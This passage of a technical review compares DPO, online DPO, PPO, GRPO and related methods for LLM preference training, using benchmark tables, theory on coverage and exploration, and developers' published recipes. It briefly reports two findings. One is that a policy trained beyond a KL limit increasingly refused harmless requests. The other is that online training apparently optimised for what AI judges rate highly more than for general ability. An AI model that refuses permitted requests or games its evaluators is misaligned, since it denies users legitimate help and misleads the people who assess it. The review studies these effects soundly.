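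The DPO policy ended up solving nothing, even though its data included correct programs and stored copies of rare good answers should give offline training an advantage. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* points out that no theoretical guarantee links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward. The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe could have lowered the probability of correct programs too, if the stored incorrect ones were already very unlikely under the model.

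DPO still performed poorly with better labels. Iterative DPO, which also used test results, scored 3.2% on CodeContests. It did no better on APPS, another set of programming problems. For APPS, the table shows the percentage of problems solved within five attempts.

| Code Llama | Difficulty | Starting model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
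| 7 billion | Competition | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 13 billion | Introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 13 billion | Competition | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 34 billion | Introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34 billion | Competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO fell below the starting model at every size, although its labels were as reliable as PPO's rewards. This may be partly because of how Xu and colleagues built the preference pairs. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and if none was correct, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. If the training problems were about as hard as the test problems, most pairs for the hardest ones would have matched a dataset solution with a failed attempt by the model, much as in offline DPO.

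PPO's benefit grew with model size, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing from it. Reinforcement learning depends on successful attempts, and a small model produces fewer of them. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the smallest model already solved 30% of the introductory problems within five attempts.

### What tuning PPO changes

PPO has many settings, and a poorly tuned run can make the method look worse than it is. Xu and colleagues began with a basic version and added three changes in turn. They rescaled the advantages (how much better or worse each answer did than expected) within each batch, used larger batches, and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. The dialogue column gives the score from a reward model not used in training, and the other columns give the percentage of problems solved.

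| | Dialogue (7B) | APPS, introductory (34B) | CodeContests, 10 attempts (34B) | CodeContests, 1,000 attempts (34B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| With larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| With a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 6.8 | 21.4 |

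On dialogue, basic PPO scored higher than both DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678), so tuning cannot explain PPO's advantage there. On APPS, PPO helped only when tuned; the basic version solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the starting model.

The CodeContests results also give some evidence of how training affects rare answers. Basic PPO solved more problems within 10 attempts than the starting model but fewer within 1,000. It made some solutions much easier to find and others harder, as expected if training narrows the range of answers. Tuned PPO improved on both measures and solved nearly twice as many problems within 1,000 attempts. Training must therefore have raised the probability of some correct programs that the starting model would not usually find in 1,000 attempts. The figures cannot show how rare those programs were. If the chance of writing a correct program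 rose from one in 3,000 to one in 500, that would be enough for PPO to probably solve the problem within 1,000 attempts when the starting model probably would not.

The moving reference model complicates the comparison, because the drift penalty no longer keeps the policy close to where it started. Ordinary DPO has a fixed reference, so the two methods optimised slightly different objectives. Moving the reference had almost no effect on dialogue, though, and added about 2 points to each code score in the table.

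PPO also needs more computation than DPO. Ivison and colleagues gave both methods the same labels, but PPO also had to generate answers, which took more than 95% of its training time. Sampling answers for more prompts at once cut a run from 60 hours to 12, but lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1, a loss almost as large as PPO's mean lead over DPO. In the faster runs, the policy had changed slightly by the time it trained on some of the answers, so the lower score is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that answers should come from the current policy or one close to it.

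A better design varies each component of training separately. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) did this with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, combining several losses with stored or newly generated answers and with a true or learned reward. At 70 billion parameters, however, the researchers could do only one run with each method's best settings, so small differences at that size are hard to interpret.

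### Prompts without labels

RLHF can also train on prompts that nobody has labelled. Ivison and colleagues measured how much this adds on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Their starting model scored 46%. PPO with general prompts from UltraFeedback raised the score to 53% with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and 58% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Their best run with prompts from GSM8K's own training set reached 62%. The targeted prompts seem to account for about 4 of the 16 points gained.

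The larger reward model accounts for another 5, but it is also a confound because, although it was trained on the same comparisons, it started from a 70-billion-parameter language model and so had mathematical knowledge that a 13-billion-parameter DPO policy could not draw on. Outside mathematics it made little difference, and the average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on about 260,000 comparisons instead of 61,000 raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, yet the policy's average fell slightly, to 61.6.

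New prompts are useful only if the reward model can accurately score the answers to them. With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, training on mathematics prompts gave worse results on GSM8K than training on UltraFeedback's own prompts. The larger reward model could make use of prompts from GSM8K itself but had difficulty with mathematics prompts from other sources.

Ivison and colleagues also replaced part of the general prompt set with mathematics and coding prompts to see whether the model would improve overall. The average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of the four reward models they tried. With Llama 3 8B and a large reward model, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, and the reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. RLHF can train on prompts that ordinary DPO cannot use, but in these experiments those prompts helped only when the target was narrow and the reward model was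 strong.

### Unfamiliar prompts after training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF generalises well, but compared it with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, not with DPO. The paper also tested best-of-16, which takes 16 answers from the supervised model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. All the main experiments used LLaMA-7B, and GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers.

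For summaries, the researchers trained on Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on both, and best-of-16 beat RLHF. Performance fell by about the same amount on news for all three methods, so RLHF led supervised fine-tuning there because it already led on Reddit. The reward model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 75.8% of Reddit pairs ranked correctly to 71.6% of news pairs.

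Kirk and colleagues tested instruction following on AlpacaEval and on a harder set of multi-step instructions. RLHF did best on both. Compared with familiar prompts, its quality fell about as much as that of the other methods on AlpacaEval, but much less on the harder set. Kirk and colleagues call the results mixed once they allow for how well each model did on familiar prompts. RLHF also had preference data that supervised fine-tuning lacked, so its advantage may come from the labels as much as from reinforcement learning, in which case DPO might share it.

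The improvement came with a loss of variety. Sixteen RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than sixteen from the supervised model. Strengthening the drift penalty lowered both quality and variety, even though a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied starting model.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended this work to DPO, again with LLaMA-7B. They added two other offline methods: KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and ORPO, which combines imitation of the preferred answers with a preference term and needs no reference model. They trained models with all four preference methods on a mixture of instructions and safety comparisons. Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. These are the percentages of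 answers that met this standard at low sampling temperature, where the model nearly always picks its most likely words.

| | Supervised | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factuality** | | | | | |
| Familiar prompts | 76.1 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 62.0 | 58.9 | 63.4 | 65.8 | 64.2 |
| Instructions with several steps | 75.8 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 77.1 |
| **Safety** | | | | | |
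| Familiar prompts | 87.4 | 94.9 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 94.0 |
| BeaverTails | 60.3 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 78.5 | 73.1 |
| DataAdvisor | 38.6 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 75.3 | 66.5 |
| **Conciseness** | | | | | |
| AlpacaEval | 53.4 | 58.4 | 31.7 | 37.8 | 53.0 |
| Instructions with several steps | 56.5 | 58.7 | 31.1 | 44.0 | 57.4 |

DPO was more factual than PPO on both sets of unfamiliar instructions, by 4.5 and 8.2 points. On two sets of harmful requests, DPO was safer on BeaverTails and PPO was slightly safer on DataAdvisor. DPO did better at offering a constructive alternative when it refused, scoring 55.8% to PPO's 42.8% on BeaverTails and 55.7% to 22.1% on DataAdvisor. DPO's answers were much less concise. On summaries of Reddit posts, also unfamiliar to these models, the two methods were within half a point of each other on factuality.

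PPO and DPO both learned to refuse harmful requests during training and carried this over to new ones. On DataAdvisor, the supervised model answered 91% of harmful requests, while PPO answered 0.4% and DPO 2.6%. Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO but still answered 88%, or 74% at a higher temperature, because it could only choose among responses the supervised model wrote. KTO and ORPO were much worse at carrying refusal over to new requests, so DPO's success does not extend to offline methods in general.

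DPO's lead on factuality is uncertain. Janiak and colleagues kept PPO's KL divergence below 6 because the model increasingly refused harmless requests beyond that point. This limit may also have held back its other abilities. A more detailed appendix table gives different error rates for PPO, equivalent to factuality scores of 65.7% and 84.2% on the two unfamiliar sets, which would put PPO ahead of DPO. The same table shows much less concise answers, so these figures may belong to an older PPO model that the paper describes as prone to long answers. If so, how PPO balances detail against brevity depends heavily on its training data.

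### When the starting model knows the new task

Karouzos and colleagues varied what the model learned before preference training, which the other comparisons held fixed. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example summaries of Reddit posts, news articles or both. They then trained it on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. For RLHF they used PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each by how it compares with the group's average. GPT-5-nano judged the model's summaries against human ones.

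| Win rate on news (%) | Fine-tuning only | Then DPO | Then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on Reddit | 36.1 | 38.3 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuned on news | 54.9 | 56.8 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuned on both | 57.3 | 68.5 | 60.7 |

After fine-tuning on Reddit alone, DPO reached 85.2% on Reddit but added only 2 points on news, while GRPO added 23. This is the clearest sign in these studies of DPO failing to carry a preference over to a new kind of prompt. When the model was fine-tuned on both Reddit and news summaries, DPO instead finished 8 points ahead of GRPO and 10 ahead of PPO, which scored 58.1%. With OLMo-3-7B, another open model, DPO led by more after the same mixed fine-tuning, scoring 66.9% to GRPO's 55.9% and PPO's 42.9%.

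PPO improved on fine-tuning by less than 3 points in both of those mixed cases, so the models may have learned little from it. DPO also did not win every comparison. When the researchers trained on preferences about engineering questions and tested on cooking questions, PPO and GRPO were both 2 to 5 points ahead of DPO after mixed fine-tuning.

Data from the new domain made a bigger difference than the choice of method. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write news summaries and treated them as preferred to the human ones. Llama's win rate was 83.4% when it was trained to imitate these summaries, compared with 80.2% for GRPO and 78.5% for DPO. The summaries are new supervision, so this result does not test how well the old preferences generalise. Training on them also made the model's answers less varied.

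Two specialised projects also favoured DPO. *StatLLaMA* (2026) trained a model for statistics and found that GRPO gave unstable gains and often harmed general abilities, while DPO produced its most balanced model. However, most of the DPO runs started from later fine-tuned versions than the GRPO runs, so the starting model may explain some of the difference. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO to train an agent for research tasks because online reinforcement learning was expensive. Its 21,000 preference pairs came from the fine-tuned model's own attempts, which avoids the mismatch between stored answers and the starting model that hurt DPO on SafeRLHF.

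## What fresh answers add to preference fitting, and what they cannot reach

Most of the full training comparisons changed both whether there was a separate reward model and whether the policy trained on its own answers. Other researchers have changed only one of these at a time, usually by keeping DPO's loss and training on new answers.

| Method | Answers the policy trains on | Source of the judgements |
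|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Stored | Stored labels |
| Preference distillation | Stored | Stored labels and a reward model's estimates |
| HyPO | Stored pairs, plus new answers without labels | Stored labels |
| Online or iterative DPO | New | Usually a reward model or an AI judge |
| RLHF | New | A reward model |

The results suggest that fresh answers account for much of RLHF's advantage, and that DPO can gain from them too. But fresh answers come from the policy, so they seldom include anything it was very unlikely to write.

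### Fresh answers without labels

HyPO, by Song and colleagues, makes the smallest change. Each step computes the ordinary DPO loss on stored pairs, then samples new answers from the policy. A second term lowers the log-probability of each new answer in proportion to log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). On average this reduces the KL divergence of the policy from π_ref, and it needs no reward model or labels for the new answers.

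Suppose an answer is missing from the stored pairs, and DPO has raised its probability from one in a million to 10%. Under HyPO, the policy soon generates this answer. Its log-ratio is 11.5, so the new term pushes strongly against it. The term does not depend on the answer's quality, so it would push just as strongly against an excellent answer.

In the summarisation experiment described earlier, HyPO improved Pythia's win rates and reduced drift, but the win rates stayed below those published for PPO. Song and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only the last four layers to save computation. DPO raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores two-turn conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at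 8.09.

### When good answers are unlikely

Judged samples help most when the best answers are ones that the starting model seldom gives, according to Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. To control how unlikely the best answers were, they used answer length as the true reward and built three preference datasets:

- Shorter answers always won, so the best answers were rare under the reference model.
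- Answers close to the average length won, so the reference model already gave good answers often.
- Shorter answers won, and the researchers cut 95% of the stored answers short, so the data no longer resembled the reference model's own writing.

They fitted a reward model to each dataset and trained a policy against it with PPO. To vary how fresh the answers were, they changed how many answers the policy wrote before each series of updates, from 64 to 256, while each update still used 64. With the larger numbers, the later updates in each series used answers from a slightly older policy.

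When shorter answers won, fresher samples led to faster learning and shorter final answers, and the effect was larger with the shortened data. When average-length answers won, freshness made almost no difference. A policy that has to move a long way needs new answers as it goes, because answers from its starting point show little about the region it is moving into. Fresher samples brought the same benefit to Pythia-1.4B on ordinary instructions, with two simpler methods in place of PPO.

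Tajwar and colleagues then ran online DPO, using their reward model to rank the fresh answers. On both datasets where short answers won, it learned faster than offline DPO and PPO and reached a better result. When average-length answers won, all the methods performed about equally. The researchers suggest that comparing a better and a worse answer to the same prompt gives a stronger and less noisy signal than PPO gets from its samples, but they don't conclude that online DPO will always beat PPO.

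Length is an unusually easy preference to generalise. A reward model that has learned to score 50-word answers above 100-word ones will probably also score 20-word answers above 50-word ones, even if its training data included no answers that short. These experiments therefore show what sampling adds when the learned reward generalises well. The tests of reward models on unfamiliar answers suggest that it does not always do so.

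### How fresh the answers must be

Online training is slow because the policy has to keep generating new answers. In Tajwar and colleagues' length experiments, PPO did about as well with eight updates on the same answers as with one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tested a wider range with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One copy of the model generated answers while another trained, and the researchers varied how many updates passed before the generating copy received the trained copy's weights. Online DPO synchronised the two after every update, and semi-online DPO after 5, 10 or 100. Offline DPO never synchronised them, so all its answers came from the starting model.

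This comparison isolates the effect of fresh answers better than most earlier experiments, because every version learned from the model's own answers and the same judge labelled them. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and DPO paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. For general requests, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers, and DPO paired the best with the worst.

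The researchers also ran GRPO, in which an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for its group. If one of four solutions is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 0.75 and theirs is −0.25 each. When all four are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. DPO skips such prompts too, because it needs both a correct and an incorrect answer to form a pair.

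The table's first column covers policies trained on mathematics, and the other two cover policies trained on general requests. AI judges scored the responses to AlpacaEval 2 and to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| | MATH500 (% correct) | AlpacaEval 2 (length-adjusted win rate, %) | Arena-Hard (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
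| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Fresh answers improved every score. The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered much less, and neither was consistently better. On mathematics, synchronising only every 100 updates gave 58.9%, as good as online DPO. The same interval made training on general requests unstable, perhaps because that run used only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them every 32 updates. These results fit Tang and colleagues' finding that lightly shuffled answers did no harm. They may also help explain why iterative DPO, in which the policy wrote new answers only between complete rounds, did less well than PPO in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

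The large gains on AlpacaEval 2 should be read with caution. Athene-RM-8B scores long answers higher, and the model's answers grew longer during training, although the researchers allowed for length when choosing which version to test. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model also beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by 62.8% to 43.5%. But its MATH500 score had fallen from 47.4% to 35.0%, compared with 67.2% for the larger model. Training had probably improved its ability to produce answers that AI judges rate highly more than its general ability.

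That fall also suggests that online training may carry over little to other kinds of task. Training on general requests lowered the mathematics score by 12 points, and training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 4. A run on both kinds of prompt scored well on both, with 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

### Why one round helps the next

Each round of sampling may also make the next round more useful. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, from January 2026, proves this for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. It measures coverage by how much those features vary. If C = 100, some combination of features varies only a hundredth as much in the data as in the answers of the policy that training is meant to reach, so each comparison carries little information about that combination.

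Offline training has the same C throughout. In online DPO, C falls with each batch as the policy's answers come to resemble the target's. If R limits how far the policy's parameters can be from the reference model's and ε is the error one is willing to accept, the number of comparisons needed is roughly

offline: C / ε²; online: the larger of C × log(R/ε) and R² / ε².

Ignoring constants, with C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, offline DPO needs about a million comparisons and online DPO about 46,000. However, online DPO needs a first batch of about C comparisons before the improvement can begin. If the starting model covers the target extremely poorly, that batch may be too large to collect.

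*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result without assuming linear features. With a KL penalty in the objective, a policy that comes close to the best achievable value must also cover the best policy fairly well. This fails without the penalty, because a policy that always gave the second-best answer could score almost as well as the best policy while never giving the best answer. But the bound contains a factor of roughly exp(2R/β), where R is now the largest possible reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 485 million, so the result explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

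The coverage paper also assumes that the labels on new answers follow people's true preferences. If a reward model supplies the labels, the policy converges to the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes.

In its experiments, a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters labelled summaries by Pythia-1.4B. Online DPO improved over five rounds, while offline DPO, which made five passes over the first round's answers, stopped improving early and then got worse. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds of online DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%. Offline DPO was slightly ahead on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (57.2% against 55.5%), and about level on most other benchmarks.

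Some of the gain from repeated rounds may come from a weaker drift penalty rather than better data. Many iterative methods, including the version of DPO that Xu and colleagues tested, make the latest policy the new reference model after each round. In the earlier example of an optimal policy for rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a second round that used the first round's policy as its reference would give the same probabilities as a single round with β halved. After K rounds, the drift penalty is effectively K times weaker, and as K grows, the policy converges on giving only the answer with the highest reward.

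The coverage paper tested this with REBEL, an online method that fits differences in log-ratios to differences in reward and moves its reference each round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and slipped to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the moving reference reached 44.1% in the fifth round and was still improving. These differences are small, and a moving reference can be useful. In the mathematics experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the reference fixed made online DPO more likely to collapse into very short answers. But offline DPO and several rounds with a moving reference differ in the strength of the penalty as well as in the answers.

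### Gains without new answers

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues kept the stored answers and added an explicit reward model. Their preference distillation gave about half the improvement of three rounds of iterative DPO, although they call the two comparable.

Distillation replaces each label with a softer target. Suppose the reward model estimates that the preferred answer would win 60% of the time. If the label and the estimate have equal weight, the target is 80%, halfway between 100% and 60%. The policy meets the target when the gap between the two implicit rewards is 1.39. If the gap grows wider, the loss narrows it, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it. The target gap is wider for pairs with a clear winner than for close calls.

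Zhang and colleagues also tested two methods that treat every label as equally doubtful. Both did worse than ordinary DPO, with average win rates of 54.7% and 58.3% against its 63.3%, so the benefit must come from the estimates for individual pairs and not from softer targets alone. They prove that training on the true probabilities would give a less noisy loss than training on single labels, because a label records only one outcome of a chance event. An inaccurate reward model adds its own errors, so the net benefit depends on how accurate the model is.

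Iterative DPO, which used a third of the prompts in each round, stayed behind offline DPO until the third round. Its average win rate was 41.2% after the first round and 61.8% after the second. The three rounds took 2.67 hours in total, compared with 1.55 for distillation and 0.92 for ordinary DPO.

With 30% of the labels flipped, the order reversed, and distillation reached 59.6% against 54.4% for iterative DPO. Iterative DPO treats the reward model's ranking of the best and worst responses as certain, while distillation preserves the reward model's uncertainty. On larger models, the gains over ordinary DPO were modest: the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 15.1% to 17.6% with Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% with Llama-3-8B.

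Together with HyPO, this partly separates the reward model's estimates from control of drift on new answers as sources of RLHF's advantage. Each helps without the other, but nobody has yet measured them side by side on one task, so their relative sizes are uncertain.

### Answers that the policy never samples

Online DPO and RLHF both rely on the policy producing a good answer by chance. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail even with perfect labels. Their example has no prompt and only two possible answers, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. In each round, online DPO samples two answers and learns which is preferred. If both are the common answer, the comparison contains no information and the policy does not change.

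For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model from which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying well short of the best policy for ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds. This is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but about 260 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. A smaller β allows the best policy to favour a rarer answer, which takes longer to find. The same problem affects PPO and offline DPO. Fresh samples fix stale data, but they can't make up for a starting model that almost never gives the right answer.

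The remedy in the paper is exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which adds one term to online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes one answer and the reference model writes another, and a person or an AI judge compares them. The next policy is the one that minimises

DPO loss on all comparisons so far + α × (sum of log π(y | x) over the reference model's answers),

where the positive number α sets the strength of the exploration bonus. The added term rewards the policy for making the reference model's usual answers less likely. Their probability has to go somewhere, so answers that the reference model seldom gives become more likely and the policy starts to try them. In the example with two answers, the comparisons say nothing until the rare answer appears, so the bonus alone decides and raises its probability. Once the policy has written it, a label shows whether it is any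 good, and a bad answer loses its probability again.

The formula behind DPO gives the bonus a more exact meaning. An answer's implicit reward equals its reward minus β log Z(x), where β log Z(x) is the highest value that the RLHF objective can reach under that reward. If the rewards of the usual answers stay the same, lowering their probability amounts to assuming a larger Z(x), and so assuming that some other answers have much higher rewards. XPO chooses the policy that implies the highest achievable value while still fitting the comparisons reasonably well, a principle researchers call optimism in the face of uncertainty. χPO takes the opposite, cautious approach, which suits a fixed dataset because no later label will correct an overestimated reward.

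XPO is designed to move probability from familiar answers to ones that nobody has compared. Displacement in offline DPO can do this unintentionally, but XPO then gets those answers judged, while offline DPO does not.

According to Huang and colleagues' summary, XPO's average shortfall from the best policy after T rounds is guaranteed to be at most of order √(C/T), multiplied by a factor that depends on the range of rewards. C is the worst-case coverage that the best possible sampling distribution could provide for the policies the network can express, so it doesn't depend on what the reference model covers. With two answers, choosing between them at random covers every policy with a ratio of at most 2, so C is no more than 2 even if the reference model gives the better answer once in a billion attempts. The number of rounds needed no longer grows exponentially as β shrinks.

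C could be very large because the number of possible texts is enormous. The guarantee is useful only if the network relates answers closely enough that judgments of a few reveal the quality of many others. It also assumes that every comparison follows people's true preferences. If a frozen reward model supplied the labels, the bonus would lead the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model had learned from, where its scores are least reliable. In a small first experiment, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched other forms of iterative DPO with significantly less preference data.

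### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the starting model?

Researchers can use reasoning problems to test what ordinary sampling can find, because a program can check the answers. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that seldom solves a problem on the first attempt may still solve it once in 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when the number of attempts, k, was large.

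| | Chance of solving the easier problem | Chance of solving the harder problem | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on a problem it could already solve, but the model has lost a solution that was already rare. The paper also found that the starting models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. It concludes that the starting model limits what this kind of training can achieve.

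A higher pass@k for the starting model doesn't prove that training taught nothing new, since a model can gain some solutions while losing a larger number of others. When a model makes hundreds of attempts at a problem whose answer is a short number, some successes may also be lucky guesses. The result doesn't always hold, either. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, basic PPO reduced the number of problems solved within 1,000 attempts, consistent with this account, but well-tuned PPO nearly doubled it.

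ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. It reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it was given. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* therefore describes the training runs it examined better than it describes reinforcement learning in general.

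*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also takes the opposing side, for training on a curriculum, in which the choice or order of problems guides learning. To see why a curriculum could help, suppose a solution needs three steps, and the starting model gets each of them right once in a thousand attempts. It will find the whole solution about once in a billion attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce it. If easier problems reward each step separately and raise its chance to one half, the model will solve the full problem about one time in eight. Each round of sampling only reinforces what the policy already does, but a series of rounds can lead to an answer that the starting model would practically never have given.

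The two sides therefore differ over whether training supplies such intermediate successes and whether it preserves enough variety for the policy to keep finding them. In the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the variety of the model's next-word choices fell sharply during online training on mathematics, with both DPO's loss and GRPO. Adding a term to the loss to preserve variety did not reliably prevent this.

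All these studies used rewards that a program could check, so they don't measure how well a learned reward generalises. They come closer to showing the most that sampling can do when the rewards are almost always right. A learned reward doesn't make rare answers easier to find, and it may score them wrongly when the policy does find them.

Training on a stronger model's answers is another way past the limit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that such training, unlike reinforcement learning, gave models new patterns of reasoning. Offline DPO can also use a stronger model's answers, but in Xu and colleagues' CodeContests experiment, having good answers in the data was not enough.

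## What developers' published training recipes show

Most experiments on DPO and RLHF used small models trained for research. Some developers of models for general use publish their training recipes, which often involve larger models and more data. These recipes show which method a developer chose, but seldom what the alternative would have produced. They come mainly from open models, because the companies with the strongest models disclose little. The two details that matter most for generalisation are who wrote the answers in the preference pairs and whether the developer also tried PPO.

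### Offline DPO in 2023

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model with offline DPO, starting from Mistral-7B. Their preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers written by other models and rated by GPT-4. They used the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Training took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

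Zephyr's developers did not run PPO themselves, but compared their model with models from other groups. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of Llama 2 Chat 70B (6.86), which Meta had trained with RLHF, and the 7-billion-parameter Xwin-LM (6.19), which was trained with PPO. On AlpacaEval, the 70-billion-parameter Xwin-LM scored 95.6% and Zephyr 90.6%. These models differed in size, starting point and data, so their ranking is weak evidence about the training methods.

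A month later, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tulu 2, described in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In a blog post of the same name, Ivison (2023) reports that Zephyr's recipe "worked straightaway" on Llama 2 models of all sizes. Most abilities held up, but scores fell on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. Ivison thinks this was probably because both fine-tuning and DPO lacked multilingual data. The post doesn't compare DPO with PPO, but Ai2 researchers published a comparison in 2024, in which PPO led by less than a point on average.

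According to Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, it was largely chance that the open models that broke through used DPO, and the UltraFeedback dataset deserved some of the credit for their success. Other developers were training strong models with PPO at the time.

### Repeated rounds in Llama 3

Meta used DPO on a much larger scale for Llama 3, whose biggest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, people talked to several recent versions of the model and compared answers from two of them. They sometimes edited the better answer to improve it. Meta then ran DPO mainly on the newest comparisons, so that the answers in the training data resembled what the current policy would write.

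Meta also trained an explicit reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. For each prompt, the latest policy typically generated 10 to 30 answers, the reward model selected the best, and the next round of fine-tuning trained the model to imitate it. Human preferences therefore shaped Llama 3 both through DPO and through a learned reward applied to new answers, as in RLHF.

Meta's researchers also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They give no scores or PPO settings with this claim. Their DPO training also used new human judgements in every round, so the result doesn't show that DPO on a fixed dataset can match PPO.

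Even with recent answers, DPO needed adjustments. The researchers added a term that rewards imitating the preferred answer, partly to stop its probability from falling. They also left formatting tokens out of the loss. Because these tokens appear in both answers, DPO was pushing their probability up and down at once. The researchers suspected that this made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

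Training the 405-billion-parameter model on programs it had written did not help by itself, and could even make the model worse. Meta then checked and tested the programs, and kept only those that passed.

### Tulu 3's comparison with PPO

Ai2 reported a more detailed comparison in *Tulu 3* (2024), which covers models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of models, and in some pairs one answer came from Tulu's own fine-tuned model. Including those pairs gave better results than using only other models' answers. The final datasets had about 271,000 pairs for the smaller model and 334,000 for the larger one.

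An early test used UltraFeedback and an early fine-tuned version of Tulu 3. It included length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | – | 55.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

The score of length-normalised DPO varied by more than 10 points depending on its settings, while the best PPO and best DPO runs were less than 2 points apart. Length-normalised DPO also had more chances to do well, with six attempts against two.

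Later in development, the researchers trained a reward model on one of their DPO datasets and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average was slightly lower than DPO's. They had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and they say that more effort might have improved PPO. The PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO, or about 14 times as much machine time.

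Tulu 3 used DPO for preferences because it needed less compute than PPO and because it is hard to tell whether a reward model will work well in training. It then used PPO for a final stage with about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Reinforcement learning was thus used mainly where it did not need a learned reward.

### DPO as a middle stage

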